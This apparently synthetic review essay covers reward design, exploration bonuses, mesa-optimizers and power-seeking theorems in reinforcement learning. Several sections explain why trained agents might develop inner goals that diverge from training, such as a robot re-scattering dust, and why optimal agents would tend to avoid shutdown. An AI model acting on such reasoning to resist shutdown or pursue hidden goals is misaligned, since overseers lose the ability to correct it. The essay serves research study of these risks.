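Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the choice of a reward as a design problem. A designer cares about some measure of success F, called fitness, and has an agent that learns by maximizing a reward r. The best reward is the one whose learner achieves the most fitness on average:

r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is the agent's life history when it learns from r, and E is the average over the environments it might live in and the chance events in its life. One candidate for r copies F, so the best reward does at least as well as that copy.

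An agent can achieve higher fitness when its reward function includes something that adds no fitness itself. In one simulation, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained one point of fitness for each step it was not hungry and none for drinking. But it could not eat while thirsty, and its thirst returned within about ten steps of a drink on average. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalized thirst. In the best one, thirst added a penalty of only 0.04 on each hungry step. Much larger penalties did worse because they kept the agent drinking when it should have been eating.

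A later experiment by Singh and colleagues tested a reward for exploring. A simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps among three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. The bird could see the worm only when it reached it, and after each meal a new worm appeared in one of the other two corridors. The bird planned its moves without taking into account which corridors it had just checked.

Each possible reward function combined a reward for eating with a reward of 1 − 1/c for taking an action the bird had last taken in the same place c steps ago. Under the best combination, the bird received 0.147 for eating and 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89 for repeating an action after ten steps.

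| What the reward was for | Worms eaten on average |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating and neglected actions | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because its model kept predicting food where the bird had found some before. The reward for neglected actions led the bird to move through the corridors systematically.

The extra reward compensates for the learner's limitations. An agent rewarded only for fitness would learn the best behaviour if it had unlimited time, a full view of its situation and a method that always finds the best policy. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who made the same point about people. Wanting only descendants would be best for someone who fully understood the world, but anyone else would do better by also wanting food and sex.

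*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* reports that a different search method also found rewards that improved learning more than the task's own reward. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, describes the problem as designing rewards for "bounded" agents, which have limits like the bird's. The theory predicts that the best reward for exploring shrinks as the learner improves. If the bird's planning took account of the corridors it had checked, the weight on neglected actions should fall towards zero.

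Gershman scores each goal for an agent that chooses its own goals as the reward the agent would get by pursuing it, minus the reward it currently expects. A goal worth 0.8 that the agent values at 0.5 scores 0.3, and the score falls to zero once the agent learns what the goal is worth. The agent would then move on, unless the rule also gave weight to the reward itself. The agent would seek information when its expectations were too low and avoid it when they were too high. An experimenter could test this by raising or lowering people's expectations before offering them early news.

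Singh's bird pursued only its own reward, as does any agent with an exploration bonus. The theory also requires a search among possible rewards. Evolution does this for animals, and engineers do it when they try out exploration bonuses and keep the ones that work. There is no such search when engineers train an agent once on a fixed reward, so the theory would apply there only if training itself built something like a new reward inside the agent.

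### Reward as a cause of learning

Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward need not become a trained agent's goal. In many methods for training neural networks, the reward only determines how the training algorithm changes the network after the network acts. The algorithm strengthens whatever computation led to a rewarded action.

Suppose a very simple agent presses a lever with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), where h is a number stored in the agent. After a press that brings reward R, the algorithm adds αR(1 − p) to h, where α is the learning rate. If h starts at 0, α is 1 and a pellet gives a reward of 1, the first rewarded press raises h to 0.5 and the chance of pressing again from 50 to 62 per cent. The update has made the agent more likely to press, but nothing in the agent represents pellets or reward.

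A larger network might press a lever because it recognizes levers, predicts pellets or predicts reward. Training strengthens whichever of these led to the press. Turner therefore expected agents to value mainly things that accompanied reward during training, and reward itself only weakly.

Whether this is right may depend on the algorithm. According to a forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning methods. Singh's simulated bird is a clear example of an agent that targets reward, because at every step it calculated which action should bring the most reward. Language models are a less clear case. They learn about the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training may strengthen computations about reward, among others.

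de Font-Reaulx describes a similar conflict in theories of human reward. Reward has to be simple enough to match the brain's innate learning signals, but it is also supposed to be what a person is ultimately trying to achieve. It is hard to find one thing that does both.

An experimenter could test Turner's claim by letting an agent choose between finishing its task without reward and getting the reward without doing the task. An agent that values reward should take the reward, and one that values the task should finish it.

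### Goals that form inside the agent

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers networks that search for ways to reach a goal of their own. It calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and its goal the mesa-objective, or inner objective. Training keeps networks that score well, whatever their inner objective is. As in the optimal reward problem, an outer process judges the agent by its results while the agent pursues something else.

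One of their examples is a cleaning robot that comes to value sweeping dusty floors. During training, sweeping always makes the floor cleaner, so the robot scores well. Such a robot would have a drive for the work itself, so if it later got a chance to scatter the dust again, it would do so to keep sweeping.

Training might favour such a goal because having it saves computation. An agent that valued only the final result would have to work out how every step contributed to it, which takes time and leads to mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about reproducing. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to realize that the injury slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later. If they are right, agents will develop more goals like sweeping when the environment is complex or when training penalizes long computation. An experimenter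 could test this by training agents with different time limits and then putting them in a room where sweeping no longer makes the floor cleaner.

Training may also fail to distinguish between two goals. Suppose pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else lights it, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that values pressing and an agent that values the light will behave identically, so training can't select between them by their behaviour. They would behave differently if the lamp were disconnected and they knew it.

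The argument applies only to networks that search for ways to reach a goal. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many networks may just be collections of useful rules, which can work without any search, as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle. They also suggest that agents may first learn goals like sweeping and later adopt goals closer to the training objective. In that case, the drive should be stronger in copies saved early in training than in later ones.

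### Values that fade and values that last

A robot that keeps sweeping may do so only because it predicts that sweeping will bring reward. These learned predictions, called the agent's value function, fade once the reward stops. A terminal value, which is something the agent values for its own sake, should persist because the activity still provides it.

In the earlier lever example, where a pellet is worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, one agent might value only pellets while another also values each press at 0.2. After n empty presses, the first agent estimates a press to be worth 0.9ⁿ, and the second estimates 0.2 + 0.9ⁿ. If doing something else is worth 0.1, the first agent stops pressing after 22 empty presses, while the second never stops because its estimate stays above 0.2.

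Trained networks make this test harder to interpret. In the simple agent described earlier, an empty press has R = 0 and leaves h unchanged, so the agent keeps pressing even though it values nothing. Many practical methods subtract the expected reward from R. An empty press then makes pressing less likely, but only until the expected reward has also fallen to zero. Further training can also alter a terminal value, because the network stores it in the same adjustable weights as everything else. Continued pressing is therefore good evidence of a terminal value only if a comparison agent known to value only pellets stops pressing under the same training.

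### Keeping options open

An agent may also seek control because control helps with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this idea. A small decision graph illustrates it:

- Going left leads to A, where the agent stays for ever.
- Going right lets the agent settle at either B or C.

Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up, and the three places are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order.

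| A | B | C | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases. If there were n places on the right, going right would be best in n/(n + 1) of the cases.

Turner and colleagues' proof relies on swapping rewards. If a reward function favours going left, swapping the rewards of A and B produces one that favours going right. So at least as many arrangements of the same rewards favour going right as going left, which is what "most reward functions" means in the theorem.

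"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a state as the average reward it could get from there, across many possible reward functions. If each place gives a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one place has a power of 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. An agent usually can't leave a shutdown state, so under most reward functions a patient agent does best by avoiding shutdown.

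This result concerns instrumental value. If A is worth 3, the agent goes left no matter how many places are on the right. Catania's pigeons and many of Munuera's participants, by contrast, preferred having options that brought them no extra reward. An experimenter could teach an artificial agent exactly what each place is worth, then deduct reward if it chooses to have access to a place it would never use. An agent that values options only as a means should forgo that access.

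The theorem assumes a finite number of states and an agent that always acts optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the second assumption and extends the result to many suboptimal ways of making decisions, as long as changing a parameter such as the reward can redirect the agent's choices.

### What changes after training

Both results cover a wide range of possible goals, but training makes some goals more likely than others. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) considered only goals for which an agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, the coin in the video game CoinRun was always at the end of the level during training, so the same behaviour was optimal for both "reach the coin" and "reach the end".

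They then imagined the agent in a new situation where it could either shut down or carry on, but could never return to a state it knew from training. The rewards of these new states had no effect on training, so swapping them produces another goal consistent with the training. If a goal makes shutdown best, swapping the shutdown reward with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting makes carrying on best, because the agent can collect the revisited reward many times but the shutdown reward only once. If there are n such revisitable states, carrying on is best under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals consistent with the training, or at least 90 per cent when there are nine.

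The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that all the goals that fit its training are equally likely, that the agent is patient and that no reward is negative. The last assumption matters when the agent is penalized for working, because if every further step has a negative reward, shutting down may be its best option. The assumption that all the goals are equally likely is also doubtful, because neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which are likely to give similar states similar rewards.

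Even if the assumptions hold, the agent avoids shutdown only as a means to whatever goal it has learned. That goal, such as running to the end of the level, is the drive that lasts beyond the training reward. An experimenter could test the prediction by training many agents on the same task, offering each a shutdown button in an unfamiliar place, and varying how many other states the agent could reach from there.

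Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that counting rearranged rewards reveals little about a particular agent, because that agent acts on the rewards it has. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most reward functions would favour going to Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead value all of Dreamland's states about equally, the number of states no longer matters, which undermines the original argument for avoiding shutdown.

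Tarsney (2025) argues more modestly in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The theory is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete power. The clearest small experiments would compare a set of options with a larger set that includes all of them.

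### Why training might remove a drive

Training can also weaken a drive. If the discount factor is 0.99, each step an agent wastes before reaching a pellet makes the pellet worth 1 per cent less. Time limits and penalties for each step also discourage wasted effort. In Singh's experiment with boxes of food, some agents played too much. Their reward functions made them keep both boxes open more often than agents with the best reward function did, and they spent less time eating.

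How strongly training discourages a habit depends on how much reward the habit loses and how often it occurs. Suppose the simple agent described earlier can choose to play on its way to food. If it plays with probability p and loses c pellets each time it does, the average update against playing is proportional to p(1 − p)c. This product is 0.25 when the agent plays half the time and loses a whole pellet each time. It is about 0.0001, some 2,500 times smaller, when the agent plays once in a hundred trips and loses a hundredth of a pellet. Training should therefore quickly remove frequent habits that lose a lot of reward, but it may leave habits that are rare or lose little reward in place for a long time.

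Training can weaken a drive only if the drive reduces the agent's reward during training. If harder work always earned more reward in training, a liking for effort would not reduce reward there, and it would become visible only in a test where harder work no longer earned more. A drive should therefore be weaker in agents that more often had to choose between following it and earning reward during training. An experimenter could vary how often harder work goes unrewarded in training, then measure how much reward each agent gives up to do harder work.

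Thorstad expects broad training to reduce such mistakes. A simple agent trained to open chests with keys may end up collecting keys for their own sake, but this seems less likely in a system trained on text about nearly every subject. Thorstad gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which rejected the idea of collecting keys and ignoring the chests. This is weak evidence because the model only described what it would do. Broad training should help most when it includes situations where collecting keys conflicts with opening chests.

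### How far the comparison with evolution goes

Evolution is an optimizer that has produced agents with goals other than its own objective, such as people who decide not to have children. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that the analogy with deep learning may not survive close scrutiny. They point out that evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly. This favours compact instructions, such as making food attractive and pain unpleasant. Deep learning adjusts a network's weights directly, which makes such shortcuts less necessary.

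Early humans could not observe their genes or learn how their actions affected genetic fitness. To care directly about spreading their genes, they would have needed innate knowledge of both. An artificial agent's training may provide much more information about its objective. In reinforcement learning, it can also provide feedback after every step, whereas natural selection acts on the results of whole lives. Training therefore has more chances to correct a drive that reduces the agent's reward.

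The argument from limited computation still applies despite these differences. A trained network has limited time to plan, so it may still benefit from valuing useful steps directly. To test how much the indirect route through DNA matters, researchers could prepare two groups of agents for the same task, training one group's weights directly and evolving short programs that build the other group's networks. If compact instructions encourage built-in drives, the evolved agents should be more likely than the directly trained ones to keep exploring or working after this no longer increases their reward.

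## Artificial agents given a reward for exploring or for control

Training might give agents drives that nobody intended, but engineers also build in drives on purpose, because an agent rewarded only for finishing a task may never find the reward.

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard example. The player collects keys and opens doors while avoiding skulls and other dangers, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent moving at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million.

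The problem grows quickly with the number of moves needed to reach a reward. If an agent has four possible moves and must make 20 correct ones in a row to earn anything, random play will succeed about once in 4²⁰ tries, or once in a trillion. Until then, the learning algorithm has no reward to learn from. In the simple lever-pressing agent described earlier, a reward of zero leaves the chance of pressing unchanged.

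Exploring too little can do more harm when actions reduce the reward. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car has to get up a hill, using the motor reduces the reward. According to *PC-MLP* (2021), agents that explored too little settled on using the motor as little as possible because they had never found the reward at the top of the hill.

Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, separate methods that explore by acting at random from methods that steer the agent towards what it knows least about. A common way to steer it is to pay it:

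total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The weight β sets how much the exploration bonus counts relative to task reward. If β is 0.1, a bonus of 1 adds 0.1 to the agent's total reward, so the agent gains by giving up 0.05 of task reward to get it.

### Novelty, surprise and learning

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. A common choice is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits. The agent earns 1 for its first visit to a state, 0.5 for its fourth and 0.1 for its hundredth, so it keeps moving on to states it has visited less.

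Counting works on a small grid but not in a video game, where the same screen rarely appears twice. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate. Their method trains a model to predict what the agent will see, then measures how much seeing a screen once more changes the model's predictions. A small change means the agent has seen similar screens many times.

Another kind of bonus, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, pays for surprise. The agent learns to predict what its next action will lead to, and its bonus is the size of its error:

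bonus = (predicted next state − actual next state)²

Predicting every pixel of a screen is hard, and most pixels don't matter. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues had the agent predict a short summary of the screen instead. They trained the summary so that the agent's last action could be inferred from it, and as a result it mostly kept the things the agent could affect.

In random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, a neural network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network learns to produce the same numbers, and the agent's bonus is the second network's squared error. The error is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the network trains on them. The correct numbers depend only on the current screen, so the agent doesn't have to predict chance events.

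An agent can also earn a bonus for learning progress, the measure that partly predicted which games people chose to play. Here the bonus is the drop in prediction error after new experience. Burda and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation and is hard to use at large scale.

To see how the bonuses differ, suppose an agent has watched 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, scored as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and its best prediction is 0.5.

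| Bonus | What it pays for | Bonus for one more toss |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 1/√N, with N about 5,000 for each side | 0.014 |
| Prediction error | (0.5 − outcome)² | 0.25 |
| Random network distillation | Error in copying the fixed network | Close to 0 |
| Learning progress | Drop in prediction error | Close to 0 |

Only the agent paid for prediction error still has a reason to watch.

### Agents with nothing but curiosity

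Researchers can also remove the task reward and leave only the bonus. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) did this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, using 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents' only reward was a bonus for prediction error. The researchers also removed the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can score well in some games just by learning to stay alive.

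Many agents learned to play anyway. Agents that used the same kind of summary as Pathak and colleagues scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, each hit left a less familiar pattern of bricks. Losing the last life brought back the full wall, which the agents had seen many times, so they learned to avoid losing. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

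Some of this success comes from how the games were designed. Burda and colleagues point out that designers guide human players by making progress lead to new things, so seeking novelty often raises the score. In a few games, including Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play.

The agents also stopped pursuing things that were no longer new. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with random network distillation, and no reward from the game score, explored more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and 21 in one run. They picked up keys and other objects along the way, but had no reason to keep doing so once it became routine, so their scores rose and fell.

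### The unpredictable screen

An agent rewarded for surprise should keep seeking out anything that stays surprising. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about a television showing random static.

Burda and colleagues built a version of it in a nine-room maze, where agents earned a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest from their starting point. Agents with only this reward never reached that room, while agents with an added curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an extra action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training, although later papers describe such agents as addicted to the screen.

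The summary that filters out what the agent can't affect probably offers little protection here, because the agent controls when the channel changes but not what picture comes next.

The same thing happened by accident in Montezuma's Revenge. The game's software sometimes repeated the agent's last move at random, so an agent close to a doorway could not predict whether its next step would take it through. Agents with a bonus for prediction error went back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points. The average was 2,497 for agents trained on the score alone, 4,753 for people, and 8,152 for agents with random network distillation.

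Once those highest-scoring agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that the exploration bonus explains this apparent thrill-seeking. Dangerous positions are hard to get into, so the agents had seen few of them and the bonus there was still high.

No picture can satisfy an agent in front of the screen, because the agent has no particular question to answer, unlike someone who wants to know how a magic trick works.

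### Paying for control

Designers can reward control as well. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can determine what it will observe later. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions A and a later observation S′:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Mutual information is the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another, and the maximum is taken over all ways of choosing actions. When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. An agent whose four moves lead to four different squares has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Its empowerment is 1 bit if the four moves lead to only two different squares, and 0 bits if it cannot move.

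Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. If an agent has two actions that always lead to different squares, its empowerment is 1 bit, but this falls to about 0.19 bits if each action leads to the other's square a quarter of the time. A television that changes at random whatever the agent does provides no empowerment.

An agent with this bonus will give up some task reward to keep its options open, as Munuera's participants did. If β is 0.2, moving from a place with 1 bit to one with 2 bits is worth 0.2 units of task reward per step. The agent's code specifies this trade-off, whereas the researchers had to estimate it for people from their choices.

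Control also differs from knowledge. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine with an alarm that will ring either once, after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Play mode never reveals this, but the display keeps responding to the agent's buttons with digits and random colours. The agent already knows how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from it.

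An agent earns the largest empowerment bonus by choosing play mode. The display can show four combinations of digit and colour, but the buttons control only the digit, so play mode provides 1 bit of empowerment. A bonus for surprise also favours play mode, because the colours stay unpredictable. A version of the count bonus favours it too if the agent collects the bonus for at least 64 steps.

A bonus for information gain, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how its world works, favours inspection mode if later rewards count for less. But some rewards for changing the agent's beliefs work less well. In another example, an agent faces 16 equally likely possibilities. It can learn four yes-or-no facts at once, which immediately identifies the right possibility, or learn three of the facts one at a time and never learn the fourth.

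Suppose the bonus is the total change in the probabilities. Learning everything at once raises one probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other 15 to zero, a total change of 1.875. Learning a single fact doubles half of the remaining probabilities and lowers the rest to zero, a total change of 1. Learning three facts one at a time therefore earns 3, so the agent gets a larger bonus by learning less. Viteri and colleagues calculated which behaviour would earn the most but did not train any agents, so a real agent might not find these strategies.

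### When a bonus changes the best policy

A helpful bonus can still lead the agent away from its task. One simulated bicycle rider earned reward for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles, because it lost no reward for moving away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher closer to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns

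F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the bicycle starts at a potential of 1, moves to 2 and returns to 1. With γ = 1, it earns +1 and then −1, so a circle brings nothing. With γ = 0.9, it earns 0.8 and then −1.1. The second amount counts as −0.99 after discounting, so the circle loses 0.19.

Over a whole episode of N steps, the potentials in the middle cancel out and the extra reward adds up to

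γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end, the total extra reward is −Φ(first state). The agent can't change where it started, so this total is the same whatever it does, and the best policy for the task stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

Most curiosity bonuses don't have this form, because they depend on the agent's whole history, while a potential of this kind depends only on the state. The hundredth visit to a room, for example, earns less than the first. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) show what can go wrong in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. Their agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth a reward of 1. It also earned β/n for its nth visit to a square within an episode.

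Suppose β is 0.02, γ is 0.995 and the agent is one step from the goal, on a square it has just reached for the first time. Waiting for a step reduces the value of the goal by 0.005 but counts as a second visit, which earns 0.02/2 = 0.01, so the agent does better by waiting. A third visit earns about 0.0067, so it should wait again. A fourth visit earns 0.005, which is no longer enough to justify waiting. The counts reset every episode, so practice doesn't remove the delay.

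Taking a bonus back after giving it restores the guarantee, and Forbes and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. One subtracts all the bonuses at the end of the episode, and the other subtracts each bonus a fixed number of steps after the agent earned it. The table shows results for the same β and γ.

| Training reward | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 635 |
| With count bonus | 61 |
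| Bonus subtracted at the end | 52 |
| Bonus subtracted ten steps later | 37 |
| Bonus subtracted one step later | 36 |

Episodes lasted at most 640 steps, so agents without a bonus almost never reached the goal. Agents with the plain bonus reached it but wasted about 25 steps, which roughly matches the calculation.

The guarantee covers the best possible policy, which an agent does not always learn. Subtracting the bonuses at the end should have removed all the wasted steps, but agents still took 52 wasted steps. The three corrected versions in the table also compare each bonus with its running average. Without that adjustment, two of them failed to learn the task.

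In some tasks, the exploration bonus needs no correction. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) includes a proof of this for a task in which an agent must reproduce a dictated sequence. An agent that gets further sees more, so it can gain bonus only by doing the task properly. If the reward comes only at the end of a sequence of k items, the proof requires the discount factor γ to be greater than (k − 1)/k, which is 0.9 for ten items.

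A bonus that fades to zero also stops distorting the agent's choices. This should eventually happen in *PC-MLP*, where the bonus is small for actions the agent has already tried. But *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that some bonuses may not fade in noisy environments, because they don't distinguish randomness from what the agent has yet to learn. To study a distracting bonus in another task, Forbes and colleagues made the prediction network learn slowly, because the bonus might otherwise have disappeared.

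### Taking the bonus away

Deleting the bonus from the training code would usually not change an agent that had stopped learning. An agent that was still learning might change its behaviour slowly. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that a bonus for reaching a new area stays in the agent's estimate of that area's value. The estimate has to fall as the agent gains experience without the bonus, like the value an animal places on a lever that no longer brings food.

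Keeping two sets of estimates avoids this. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) describes an agent that learns separate estimates of each action's value for the task and for exploring, and acts on a weighted sum of the two. Setting the weight on exploring to zero immediately removes the drive to explore.

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) splits the agent into two policies. One explores, and the other learns from the same experience using only the task reward. When the exploring policy was rewarded only with exploration bonuses, the two policies behaved more differently. In one environment, the second policy still solved the task, although the exploring policy never earned much task reward. In a harder environment, learning from behaviour so different from its own seemed to hold the second policy back.

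Bonuses can also shrink during training. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared several approaches on 61 Atari games. An agent with a constant bonus from random network distillation had only a 49 per cent chance of beating an agent trained on the score alone. The bonus helped a lot in games like Montezuma's Revenge, but it distracted agents in games where points were easy to find.

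Gradually reducing the bonus gave better results overall. In the games where the constant bonus had helped, agents with a shrinking bonus did about as well on average, though scores varied too widely to rule out a difference. Agents may need the bonus to find rewards but not to keep collecting them. But a fixed schedule doesn't suit every game. Chen and colleagues also developed a method that raises or lowers the weight on the bonus during training. It had a 65 per cent chance of doing better than training on the score alone. In the game Carnival, the method increased exploration near the end, and the score rose sharply.

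Agents keep exploring as long as they keep receiving the bonus. The agents in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) seemed never to stop exploring, and different runs made progress at very different times. Researchers did not, in any of these experiments, remove the bonus from a fully trained agent and continue training it on the task alone. Doing so would show how long the drive to explore lasts without the bonus, especially if the agent were compared with one that had never had a bonus.

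### Exploration bonuses in language models

Engineers now use similar bonuses to train language models. A model rewarded for correct answers may settle on one way of answering and stop trying others, much as a game-playing agent may stay in the first room.

The method in *CDE* (2025) pays a model for correct answers and adds a bonus for answers that the model itself finds surprising. The bonus can't exceed a set fraction of the original reward:

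total reward = r + ω × min(κ|r|, αB)

Here r is the reward for the answer, B measures the surprise, α scales it, κ sets the limit and ω is a weight that usually falls during training. If a correct answer earns 1, κ is 0.5 and ω is 0.2, the bonus for surprise is at most 0.1. A wrong answer that earns 0 gets no bonus, however surprising it is. With rewards of 0 and 1, the bonus can affect which correct answers the model becomes more likely to give, but it cannot make a wrong answer worth more than a correct one.

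*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) tested a language-model agent with and without an exploration bonus on one task, mixing paints in a simulated science laboratory. Without the bonus, the agent stopped improving at a lower level. Halving the bonus, doubling it or replacing it with random network distillation made little difference to the final result. The researchers left the bonus out from the start of training, so the comparison shows that it helped the agent learn, but not what would happen if it were removed later.

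*CURIO* (2026) describes a method in which a model keeps learning while it works on open-ended problems. The weight on its curiosity bonus starts high, falls to half by the middle of training, and then declines to a minimum above zero, so the model still earns something for curiosity when training ends. If all its attempts at a problem receive the same task reward, the method skips them, and they earn no curiosity bonus.

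If a language model seeks out new information, it may therefore be because an engineer rewarded it for doing so.

### Drives with a known source

Designers can build in a drive without choosing what the agent will pursue. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) gave their agents no task reward. The agents first learned how a grid world worked, then kept a tally of the states they experienced and came to prefer the common ones. The researchers wrote this rule for turning familiarity into preference, but they didn't tell the agents which squares to prefer. The agents settled in a small part of the map when it stayed the same, but when the researchers kept changing it, the agents' preferences stayed uncertain and they continued to explore.

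The agent that leaves its task to watch a screen was also given its drive by a designer. It shows how a drive for novelty can look from the outside, and how much task reward an agent can lose by following it. It isn't evidence that an agent trained on the task alone would develop such a drive. But because researchers know where the drive came from, they can use the agent to check whether a test for hidden drives works.

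## What agents trained on task reward alone come to pursue

An agent can learn to explore without an exploration bonus if exploring helps it earn more task reward later. Duan et al. and Wang et al. showed this in 2016 by training each agent on many related tasks, an approach called meta-reinforcement learning. The agent is a neural network that keeps a memory of its recent actions and their results. Training adjusts the network's weights so that it uses this memory well in new tasks. The weights then stay fixed, and the agent adapts to each new task through memory alone.

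An agent trained on task reward alone should explore more when exploring brings more reward. Mikulik and colleagues found in 2020 that networks trained this way on simple prediction and gambling tasks behaved much like an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs each possibility by its probability given the evidence so far. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) start from the same view of networks that learn from their context in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*. An agent that exactly matched an ideal reward-maximizing learner would explore only to gain later reward and would have no separate drive to explore.

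### Removing the reasons to explore

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, examined three conditions that should make exploring worthwhile: the task repeats, the agent remembers earlier attempts, and training credits actions for later rewards. Their agents were versions of Llama 3.2, a small open language model, trained to estimate the reward each action would bring. In one task, the agent chose among three slot machines with unknown odds. After each choice, there was a 1/n chance that new machines would replace the old ones, so a set lasted n choices on average.

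A simple case shows why all three conditions matter. Suppose a familiar machine always pays 0.6, and an untried one always pays either 1 or 0, with equal probability. Trying the new machine loses 0.1 on average the first time. Half the time it pays 1, which gives the agent an extra 0.4 on every later choice, or 0.2 per choice on average. When n is 30, the agent can expect 29 more choices, so trying the new machine gains 29 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 5.7. Trying it loses 0.1 on average if the machines change after every choice, if the agent forgets what it found, or if training counts only the current choice.

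The second task was Frozen Lake, in which the agent crosses a grid with holes in it to reach a goal. Each map lasted for n attempts on average. In both tasks, a score of 0 means the agent did no better than random play, and 1 means it did as well as an agent that already knew the best choices.

| Condition | Slot machines | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Task repeats 30 times on average, long memory, credit for later rewards | 0.70 | 0.67 |
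| No repetition | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Very short memory | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| No credit for later choices or attempts | About the same | 0.41 |

These scores measure how much reward the agents earned, not how much they explored. When the machines change after every choice, an agent can't use anything it learns, so it would score about 0 even if it kept trying unfamiliar machines. The same is true of an agent that forgets. The low scores show that exploring no longer earned more reward, but not that the agents stopped exploring. Rentschler and Roberts also set the length of the memory before training, so training never rewarded the forgetful agents for exploring. To test for a drive to explore, one would have to tell an agent that had already learned to explore that its next choice was the last, and see whether it still tried an unfamiliar machine.

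Some runs of Frozen Lake suggest that the agents did not value exploration for its own sake. Agents usually searched widely at first and later kept to paths that led to the goal. When an agent found the goal early, it sometimes stopped exploring altogether. An agent that valued exploration itself would have had a reason to continue.

The slot-machine agents that received no credit for later choices are more puzzling. By the calculation above, they should have avoided any machine with a lower expected payout than a familiar one. But they still varied their choices at first, varied them less as they gained experience, and scored about as well as before.

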